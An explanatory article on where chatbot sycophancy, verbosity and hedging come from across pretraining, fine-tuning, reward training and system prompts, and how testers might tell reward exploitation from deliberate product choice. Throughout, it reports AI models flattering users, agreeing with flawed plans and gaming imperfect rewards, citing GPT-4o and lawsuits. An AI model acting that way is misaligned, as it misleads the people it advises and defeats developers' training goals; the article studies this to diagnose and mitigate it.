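# Reward Exploitation or Product Choice: Explaining Warmth, Length, Hedging and Agreeableness in Deployed Chatbots

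## What can make a chatbot warm, wordy, cautious or agreeable?

The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are language models that companies have trained and set up to hold conversations. They tend to be friendly, write more than the question needs, hedge their claims, and agree with the user. Researchers use the term sycophancy for flattery or agreement that comes at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To explain why a particular chatbot behaves this way, one has to know what text it learned from, what its developer rewarded, and what instructions it runs under. The developer's intentions also matter, since a company may well want a friendly product.

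Suppose a woman plans to sell fresh bread by post at £4 a loaf, but her plan leaves out postage, which would cost about another £4. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks what it thinks. The chatbot calls the idea inspired and writes six hundred words about its strengths. It mentions delivery once, near the end, in a sentence about how costs can vary and how a financial adviser may be able to help. When she answers that customers will surely pay extra, the chatbot agrees. Its replies are warm, long, cautious and agreeable, but they give her almost no useful advice.

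Real replies have gone further. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted part of a reply in which GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius, days before OpenAI finished rolling the model back to an earlier version. Milder cases are common, but how common depends heavily on the topic. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 praised users beyond what their work merited in 53.9% of replies on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies on moral questions and 1.3% on economics. Most of the excess praise was for what the user had written, as in the bread case, and little was for the user as a person. Anthropic's own classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships, according to a 2026 passage that Willison quoted.

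### The stages, in order

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no settled role as an assistant. It could still produce the bread reply. If a founder asks for opinions on a page, the base model will write whatever tends to follow on such pages, which is often encouragement.

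There is evidence that deference starts in pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the odds moved towards B. Every base model, which has only been pretrained, already deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim moved the odds further than an unreliable person's. When the user objected to an answer, base models largely kept it, while every later checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did. On this evidence, pretraining could explain the praise in the bread reply more easily than the backing down over postage.

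Post-training is the whole process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses from humans or existing models. If those examples compliment every business plan, the model will learn to do the same, even if no score rewards compliments.

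Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through this stage. One of their tests scores replies for emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance, and acceptance of the user's framing, which together describe the bread reply fairly well. The average rate of these behaviours rose during SFT from 52.9% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 47.5% to 74.5% in Tülu 3. Later training changed each figure by at most four points. The sets of training examples that ranked highest for sycophancy often involved personas and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". Larger commercial models had generated a sizeable part of the examples, so some of the flattery may have come from another laboratory's training.

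The next influence is preference data, which are judgements about which of two replies is better. A rater who sees a blunt verdict on the bread plan beside a kind one may pick the kind one. Developers can train the model directly on such pairs (direct preference optimisation) or use them to build a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and scores new replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the second method mathematically. When raters favour replies that affirm the user's position, the reward model's scores favour agreement too.

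A reward signal is any score that reinforcement learning uses to make some answers more likely and others less. A reward model supplies one kind of signal, and developers normally combine several. OpenAI says its signals include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published guidelines and liked by users, and that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) notes that a reward model may score answers highly for their length or style merely because those features went together with human preference in its training data. A six-hundred-word reply could then score higher than a sixty-word one just because it is longer.

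The signals change nothing until reinforcement learning acts on them. The model writes replies to a prompt, the signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Shapira and colleagues work with an idealised version that fits in one line:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The formula shows that this stage amplifies existing behavior. A reply that had zero probability before this stage still has zero probability after it, and a habit that the model already shows half the time has the most room to shift. So reinforcement learning could turn occasional gushing over business plans into a fixed habit, but it could not introduce gushing that the model had no chance of producing beforehand.

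After training, people choose which version to release. A developer may first run an A/B test, giving two versions to random groups of users and comparing their ratings or usage. A company that always ships the better-liked version selects for flattery across releases, even if no training run rewards it.

The operator of a deployed model can place a system prompt before the conversation, containing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. One line telling the model to encourage new founders could produce the whole bread reply from a model that would otherwise have asked about postage. Such effects can be unintentional. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that GPT-4o's launch prompt "had unintended behavior effects". Operators also write instructions to counter a model's tendencies, such as telling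 it not to open with praise.

A user's settings and past conversations can also affect a chatbot's replies. The baker may have asked for a supportive tone in her settings, or the product's memory may include last week's conversation, in which she said that everyone was discouraging her. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Where it entered, and whether anyone wanted it

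Each stage could produce or at least strengthen the same reply, and what the developer thought of the result is a separate question at each one. A behaviour is a deliberate product choice if the developer wanted it in the product, however it got there. It is a tolerated side effect if nobody asked for it but the developer knew about it and released it anyway. Otherwise it is unwanted, meaning the developer missed it or would have removed it. The table gives invented examples of each category for the four main points of entry.

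| Where it entered | Wanted | Tolerated | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Testers like the chatty tone of web forums, and the team preserves it | The model defers to confident founders; the team knows and ships | The model echoes sales pages, and nobody notices |
| Example answers | A style guide tells writers to open with encouragement | The examples run long; testers grumble; the release goes ahead | An older model wrote the examples, and its flattery came along |
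| Reward | Warm replies earn extra points by design | Points for thoroughness also lengthen replies, and the team accepts it | Users upvote praise, so praise crowds out advice |
| System prompt | "Be encouraging to new founders" | A line asking for friendliness also adds padding, and the operator keeps it | A line about matching the user's mood yields agreement with bad plans |

A single release can combine an intended change with a side effect. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that average length on a set of health questions fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. On all six measures in OpenAI's safety report, the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer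 than the August model. OpenAI chose the shorter answers, but the extra errors look like a side effect it tolerated, since it measured and published them and still released the model. This evidence doesn't show how OpenAI shortened the replies, because new training examples, a reweighted reward or a new prompt could each do so.

### What counts as reward exploitation

Reward exploitation is a behaviour that grows in training because the reward signal scores it higher than the signal's designers wanted. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking". *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* defines reward hacking as a mismatch between the proxy reward used in training and the true reward, which is often unavailable, so that the model gains on the proxy through loopholes but does badly on the real goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links it to Goodhart's law, which holds that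 an imperfect measure breaks down once people optimise hard against it.

As an invented example, suppose a blunt reply to the bread plan is worth 8 to the user and a gushing one 3. The developer can't measure worth directly, so it averages two signals. A reward model gives the blunt reply 8 and the gushing one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9, so the blunt reply averages 6 and the gushing one 7. If the model gushes one time in five before reinforcement learning, the formula above gives 40% gushing at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. By β = 3, the mean proxy score has risen from 6.2 to 6.8 while the mean worth of the replies has fallen from 7.0 to 3.8, which is reward exploitation. The result also depends on how the signals are weighted. If user ratings had counted for a fifth of the total, the blunt reply would have led by 7.2 to 5.8, and the same training would have made gushing rarer.

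In a variation on this example, the developer is building a morale-boosting companion for nervous founders and, after thinking about it, itself rates the gushing reply 7 and the blunt one 6. All the figures in the training run are unchanged, and the model again ends up gushing 83% of the time. The developer wanted warmth and got it, so the model has not exploited the reward. Anyone who thinks the product is bad for founders is disagreeing with the developer's judgement.

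Knowing that a trait came from reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether anything went wrong. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction. When a program can check answers, a reward that favours bad ones is misspecified. But when the reward comes from people's comparisons, a tilt towards agreement reflects what those people liked, and the reward model may be predicting their preferences perfectly. The exploitation then lies in the difference between what the raters liked and what the designers wanted, which isn't represented anywhere in the training run.

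Reinforcement learning can also increase a behaviour that its reward does not appear to favour. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points in its last training stage, which used verifiable rewards, the kind developers use to train reasoning. This rise seems at least as likely to be a side effect of learning something else as the result of a loophole in the reward.

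"Intended" is just as loose a label, since a developer who wants warmth has several ways to get it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists both context-appropriate warmth and the avoidance of sycophancy among the defaults for the company's models. The Model Spec is a behaviour document, a developer's public statement of how its models should behave; Anthropic's constitution is another. OpenAI could teach the warmth through example answers, through a reward for following the Spec, or through a system prompt. OpenAI also says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that it treats this as a serious bug. The bread reply is only partly intended, because OpenAI wanted its kindness but not its silence about postage. The list of defaults also changes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports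 that the revision of 29 October removed most of the detailed style guidance and left manner largely to each user's preferences.

### Who needs the answer

Engineers need to know the cause of a behavior because different causes need different repairs. An operator can delete a line from a system prompt in minutes. A faulty reward calls for new weights or a penalty, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops reinforcement learning from making sycophancy worse. Their penalty keeps sycophancy at its level before reinforcement learning, so it would not remove flattery the model had already learned from example answers. For that reason, Yang and colleagues want mitigation to start with the choice of training data.

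People often cite released chatbots as evidence that models exploit their rewards. The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If a deliberately warm product and an exploited reward would each produce a given warm reply about equally often, the ratio is close to one and the reply supports neither explanation over the other. Studies also disagree about which stage of training produces sycophancy. Yao and colleagues review work that traces it to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, and they attribute part of the disagreement to measurement. Counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how much the user influences the model with how confident the model was in its original answer.

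Courts have begun to face the same question. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) highlights the allegation of "sycophantic design". Another complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states present sycophancy as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. These are allegations, and the states' claim is about the company's purpose. It would fit a company that chose flattery, or perhaps one that saw it in testing and released the model for the sake of engagement. If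 a reward misfired without anyone noticing, that would suggest carelessness, which is a different accusation and needs different documents to prove.

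## Why can conversations alone not settle the cause?

Conversations are easy to collect, so a tester who suspects that a flawed reward made a chatbot too agreeable will probably start there. Suppose the tester replays the baker's exchange about postage 10,000 times, and in 64% of runs the chatbot agrees that customers will pay extra. With that many runs, chance would rarely shift the figure by more than a point. The tester would know almost exactly how often the chatbot agrees in this exchange, but not whether training made it more agreeable, less agreeable or neither.

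The reason lies in the formula for reinforcement learning introduced earlier, which in full reads:

p_trained(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

In this formula, x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply. p_start and p_trained are the probabilities of y before and after reinforcement learning, and r is the reward for y. β is again the training pressure, so when β = 0 the probabilities don't change. The rescaling term Z is the sum of p_start × e^(β × r) over every possible reply.

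The formula comes from a trade-off. A model that trains for reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the average of log(p_trained ÷ p_start) over the trained model's replies, which is zero if the two models are identical. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus 1/β times this penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the solution step by step. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This happens only when r − (1/β) × log(p_trained ÷ p_start) has the same value for every reply. So log(p_trained ÷ p_start) must equal β × r plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula, with Z absorbing the constant. The objective has a single peak, so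 there is no other solution. (Fan's own β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value there means weaker pressure.)

Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues note that common algorithms approach it when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Imperfect training adds more unknowns for the tester.

### Different histories, same chatbot

To apply the formula to the bread case, sort the replies into those that agree with the baker and those that don't, and assume for simplicity that all replies of one kind earn the same reward. Z then cancels, which leaves:

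trained odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(β × reward advantage of agreeing)

A model that agrees 40% of the time before training has odds of agreeing of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If β times the reward advantage of agreeing is 1, training multiplies those odds by 2.72, to 1.81, so the model then agrees 64% of the time. A model that started at 64% and gained no reward advantage also ends at 64%. The table adds two more histories that lead to 64%, and its last column shows how often a new model that starts at 30% would agree after training with each row's reward and β.

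| Agreement before reinforcement learning | β × reward advantage of agreeing | Agreement after | Same reward, new model starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.77 | 64% | 87% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 64% | 54% |
| 64% | 0 | 64% | 30% |
| 90% | −1.62 | 64% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the reward discouraged agreement and training reduced it by 26 points, so a tester who blamed the reward for this chatbot's agreeableness would be wrong about the direction of its effect. The rows also lead to very different forecasts for the next model, although no conversation with the current one could show which row applies.

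These four rows are examples of a general result. For any starting model that gives every reply at least some chance, setting the reward to log(p_trained ÷ p_start) ÷ β makes the formula return exactly the trained model that the tester observed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that one can recover the reward from the trained model by rearranging the formula this way. The calculation needs the starting model, which the tester doesn't have.

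Even if the starting model were available, some details of the reward would stay hidden. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply does not change any reply's probability, because Z grows by the same factor. Doubling the rewards and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats β as something that the reward can absorb. The formula also uses only the weighted total of the developer's signals. An advantage of 1 for agreement might come entirely from user ratings, or from a reward model that favours agreement by 3 and a factual check that opposes it by 2.

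Background knowledge can make some rows more plausible than others. Yang and colleagues found high rates of validating, compliant replies in small open models straight after supervised fine-tuning, so a high starting rate is plausible. But that evidence comes from checkpoints of other models, not from conversations with the released chatbot. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* that methods without training checkpoints struggle to separate a model's earlier tendencies from what the reward reinforced. A released chatbot may also run under a hidden system prompt, which would further change its replies.

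Copying example answers and training on reward can also lead to the same model by design. Fan shows this for reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning. The developer samples replies from the starting model, gives each one a weight of e^(β × reward), and trains the model to reproduce the weighted set. Under ideal conditions, the training target is exactly the distribution that the formula describes. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, methods that received equally fine-grained feedback made nearly identical updates when the starting model covered the relevant replies well, and diverged when it did not. So a developer whose scoring rule overrates flattery could pass that flaw to the model through example answers, without any reinforcement learning.

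### Where the developer's wishes would have to come in

The formula has no term for what the developer wanted, because r is only the score used in training. The model that started at 40% and gained an advantage of 1 could have come from a company that deliberately added a bonus of exactly 1 for supportive replies. It could also have come from a company that wanted no bonus, where the raters' liking for agreement supplied the 1. The two companies would release identical chatbots. The model that started at 64% is no less ambiguous, because one company might have picked its example answers to reach that figure while another never measured it.

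In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. As Skalse and Abate (2024) put it informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward would not affect the data.

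One of the agents they study chooses actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the actions' value. Two kinds of change to the reward leave this agent's behaviour the same. One redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. The other adds an amount when the agent enters a situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If a chatbot's whole reply counts as a single action that ends the episode, the only such change left is adding a constant to the reward of every reply to the same prompt, which doesn't affect how the replies compare.

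That mild result doesn't apply to released chatbots, because the agent it describes has no earlier habits. The formula above matches that agent's case only if the starting model gives every reply the same probability. An analyst who assumed this in the bread case would infer an advantage of 0.58 from 64% agreement, when the true figure could be 2.77 or −1.62. The usual remedy doesn't apply either. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that an observer can recover the reward of this type of agent, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. Sending a chatbot more varied prompts doesn't provide this, because each new prompt has its own unknown starting rate as well as its own reward.

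Skalse and colleagues' test for whether the ambiguity matters does carry over. They treat ambiguity as a problem only if the rival rewards would lead to different results in the application at hand. A baker deciding how far to trust the chatbot needs only the 64%, so it doesn't matter to her which row of the table is true. It does matter to an engineer who is about to train the next model.

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports reward models that separated toxic from non-toxic sentences. Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, which the paper considers a strength because each may reflect a different human preference. *Learning from Failures* (2025) treats this ambiguity as an obstacle that such methods inherit. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution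 over possible objectives, which narrows over successive rounds of evidence. Even if these methods fully succeeded, they would reveal only the reward that best explains the model's behaviour, not whether anyone at the company had wanted that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) come closest to that further question in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included), and ask whether an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly could work out the pair. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour given that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

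Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such silly planners. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to regenerate it, and the silly pairs contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. Examples are a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, a person who wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds, and a person who wants the reverse and always fails. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with a less formal argument, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the silly ones. Choosing it takes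 what they call normative assumptions about what people tend to want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply.

The same reasoning applies with the company in place of the person. Its wishes for the product are the reward, and its development process, including its errors, is the planner. A chatbot that agrees 64% of the time is equally consistent with a skilled company that wanted an agreeable product, a clumsy company that wanted a blunt one, or a company with no view on the matter. Inferring what the company wanted therefore requires an assumption about its competence.

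The theorem is less discouraging in practice because it concerns an observer who sees only behaviour and has a general preference for simple explanations. Someone investigating a company may also have its prompts, published guidelines, internal messages and earlier releases. Strictly speaking, these are more behaviour, and reading the guidelines as sincere is itself an assumption. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make such assumptions about one another every day and often agree. The assumptions still need care. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of how wishes produce behaviour led to large errors in inferring the wishes, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

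### Likelihood ratios

Several explanations fit the conversations equally well, so the investigator needs observations that are more probable under one explanation than another. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing an observation's probability under one explanation by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds between the two explanations by this ratio gives the updated odds. The training formula uses the same arithmetic, and Fan describes it as a generalised Bayesian update in which the starting model serves as the prior.

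A chatbot's long, warm answers could have three explanations. Either the developer wanted them ("deliberate"), or nobody did and they came from example answers ("imitated") or from reward exploitation ("reward-produced"). This example uses invented numbers, leaves out tolerated side effects, and gives each explanation a starting probability of one third. The investigator first sees the long, warm answers, then finds a counter-instruction in the system prompt, a line telling the model to be brief and not to gush.

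| | Deliberate | Imitated | Reward-produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of long, warm answers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief after seeing them | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a counter-instruction | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Belief after finding it | 6% | 47% | 47% |

The warm answers, however many we collect, can't distinguish the three explanations because all three make them equally likely. The counter-instruction is eight times as likely if nobody wanted the trait as it is if the developer did, which lowers the probability that the trait was deliberate to about 6% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4 + 0.4)). The other two explanations remain equally probable, since an operator has as much reason to suppress a copied habit as a rewarded one. Distinguishing them would take another kind of evidence, such as a saved copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

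Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources of data about a reward are ambiguous in different ways, with neither containing all of the other's information, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. They add that most of the sources they examined have similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed.

The figure of 0.05 depends on an assumption about how coherent the company is. As Armstrong and Mindermann observe, one can't compute the probability of behaviour given a wish without first assigning probabilities to the possible planners. Suppose that nine companies in ten are coherent, and that a coherent company that wants warmth has a 2% chance of writing a prompt against it. In the remaining tenth, the people who write the prompts work at odds with the people who train the model, and the chance is 32%. The average is then 5%. If half of all companies were incoherent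 in this way, the average would be 17%, and the same counter-instruction would leave the probability of "deliberate" at 18%.

The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs. Someone who was 80% sure that the warmth was deliberate, and split the rest evenly between the other two explanations, would put one third on each after finding the counter-instruction. That is a large shift, but it doesn't settle the cause.

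Conversations can sometimes help show whether the developer wanted a trait. Few companies would choose to have a product call a joke business plan genius, as GPT-4o did. If copying and reward exploitation each made such a reply ten times as likely as deliberate choice did, the reply would lower the probability of deliberate choice from a third to about 5%. This depends on an assumption about what companies want, and the reply still would not show whether copying or reward exploitation caused the trait.

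Multiplying ratios also requires that the observations be independent, given each explanation. If the same counter-instruction appears in two successive versions of a system prompt, counting it twice would push the probability of "deliberate" below 1%. But if the operator copied the old text into the new version, the second appearance adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 6%.

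## How can the system prompt be ruled in or out?

The system prompt is the one possible cause that outsiders can sometimes remove. They cannot undo a model's training, but programmers can use an application programming interface (API) to ask many commercial models the same question with and without a given set of instructions.

To run this comparison, a tester first has to know what operators set at deployment, which can be a lot, as Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows. The version dated 9 November instructs the model to use a warm tone, brief replies and short caveats, and a separate line at the end tells it to keep outputs reasonably concise. On financial questions, the model is told to give facts rather than confident recommendations and to note that it isn't a financial adviser. So the vague remark about financial advisers in the baker's reply could come from an instruction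 alone. The user's own style settings and memory add to these instructions.

Personality presets are another such setting. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" preset, which ChatGPT offered until March 2026, had its own system prompt describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor.

### Removing the prompt

Suppose the tester wants to know whether an operator's prompt makes a chatbot agree with the baker that customers will pay extra for postage. The test has five steps:

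1. Choose one model in the API and keep to it. An identifier with a date in it, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, is safer than one ending in "latest", which the company can point at a newer model.
2. Fix the questions before looking at any answers.
3. Send each question many times with the operator's prompt and many times without it. Start a new conversation each time, keep memory off, and leave every other setting alone.
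4. Have a grader who doesn't know which replies had the prompt mark whether each one agrees.
5. Compare the two rates.

The number of samples matters because the same model gives different answers to the same question. With 25 replies in each group, the 24-point gap between rates of 64% and 40% has a margin of error of about 27 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 replies in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points. The table shows three invented results with 400 replies per group.

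| Agreement with the prompt | Agreement without it | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 62% | The chatbot agrees about as often without the prompt, so the cause lies elsewhere |
| 64% | 15% | The prompt produces most of the agreement |
| 64% | 85% | The prompt restrains a habit the model already has |

An empty prompt isn't always the best comparison, since adding any text can change a model's answers. *SyPS* (2026) therefore measures sycophancy under several wordings against a neutral prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applies the same idea to user profiles, comparing system prompts that contain the user's own profile, a very different person's profile, or no profile. If the other person's profile raises agreement as much as the user's own, the model isn't tailoring its agreement to that user.

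Memory has to be off because it can raise agreement by itself. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from extracting notes from those chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement in aligned models, but found no increase from user context in GPT-5.1.

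Prompts can have large effects. *FIGS* (2026) ran eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy, under a baseline prompt and under one that asks for accuracy first. Every model was clearly less sycophantic under the accuracy prompt, and repeating an identical run moved the rates by only 3 to 5 points. This doesn't show that the baseline prompt caused the sycophancy, because a prompt can suppress a habit equally well whether it came from example answers, reward or another prompt.

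### Apps and APIs

A tester who doesn't have the operator's prompt might instead compare the chatbot's app with the API, reasoning that only the app has the prompt. This is much weaker evidence, because the two may run different models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) matched each chat product to the closest documented API model and used a fresh chat window for every query. It notes that providers don't generally reveal which checkpoint answers in the app, so its results compare two systems that may not run the same model.

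The API and chat versions of a model don't always differ in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o in the API showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, on average, as ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, which also referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and the chat version behaved worse. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the chat apps and got less hostile answers from the API, although one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions. Either a hidden system prompt or a different checkpoint could produce any of these gaps.

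In Claude's app, Anthropic sends some questions meant for its Fable models to Opus 5 as a safeguard. It estimates that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those cases cluster on particular topics, so a tester studying one of them could compare two models without knowing it.

Developers can avoid most of these problems because they know which model they are running. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. An outsider can repeat that test only if the company publishes the prompt and offers the same model in the API.

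### Grok in 2025

A prompt's effects are sometimes visible without a formal test. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began telling users of the social network X about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that these statements were unrelated to what users had asked, and that Grok was answering normally again after a few hours. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May.

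Outsiders had evidence besides xAI's word that the system prompt was responsible. The episode lasted only a few hours, and training a habit into or out of a model usually takes far longer. The irrelevance of the statements also fits this explanation. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) notes that models tend to talk about whatever is in their system prompts, because that text can overwhelm a short question.

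It is harder to say whether anyone wanted the result. Whoever edited the prompt presumably did, but xAI didn't name the person, and "unauthorised" is the company's own description. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had given the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, the company promised to review prompt changes more strictly, monitor Grok around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub.

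Companies also edit system prompts as a quick fix. OpenAI did this in April 2025 as a stopgap while it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI undid its own edits. A company that fixes a problem this way hasn't necessarily found its cause. If undoing an edit restores normal behaviour, the edit was probably to blame, but adding a new line can hide a fault in the model.

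### What counter-instructions show

Anthropic's archive of Claude prompts goes back to July 2024, as Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, although Neowin called xAI's publication a first for a frontier AI company. The archive is especially useful for its instructions against behaviors such as flattery. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025) forbids the model to open by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating: "It skips the flattery and responds directly." This was almost the last line of the prompt when Claude 4 came out in May 2025. By August, Anthropic had added a passage asking Claude to evaluate ideas critically instead of automatically agreeing with them.

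Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, calls the line on praise a hot-fix. He infers from the timing that Anthropic had too little time to train against the same behaviour, since OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o had come only about a month earlier. Even if he is wrong, companies have little reason to forbid something their models rarely do, and Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of what the model used to do before someone told it to stop. A counter-instruction is therefore usually strong evidence that the company doesn't want a trait and that the trait comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

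There are at least two exceptions. A line can be a precaution against a rare but serious problem. For example, Willison (2026) observes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic added a long ban on reproducing lyrics to the Fable 5.1 prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. A line can also offset another line in the same prompt. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) asks for a warm tone and then says that Claude is still willing to push back. If the first instruction makes the model too agreeable, the second may be there to correct for that instruction rather than for training.

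A removal test can show whether flattery comes from the system prompt or the model. The tester runs the model with the full prompt, then with the instruction against flattery removed, then with no prompt. If flattery appears only in the second run, another line in the prompt is producing it. If it also appears in the third, the model already tends to flatter without a system prompt.

None of these runs would show how the model acquired the habit. Anthropic's ban on opening praise, like the counter-instruction in the earlier worked example, makes it unlikely that the company wanted the praise, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to give it by copying or through reward.

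A system prompt line that asks for a trait is evidence that the company wants it. Anthropic clearly wants warmth, for example, because its prompts for Opus 4.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all ask for a warm tone. But the models might be equally warm without that line, and the only way to find out is to remove it and compare the responses.

A removed counter-instruction is harder to interpret than a new one. The prompt for Opus 4.5 dated 18 January 2026 no longer mentions opening praise, and neither does the November prompt for Opus 5. Perhaps training had solved the problem, or Anthropic thought that other lines in the prompt covered it. Willison tested a similar case with Claude 4, whose prompt lacked its predecessor's fixes for counting letters and for altered versions of classic riddles. The model counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly both in the app and through the API. It still got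 an altered riddle wrong in both, and putting the old hint back into the system prompt didn't help. These are single trials, but they show that a company may drop a line while the fault remains.

The system prompt for Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The Opus 4.7 prompt omitted this line in April 2026, and Willison wrote that this was presumably because the new model no longer overused the words. The line was back by 1 September in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late.

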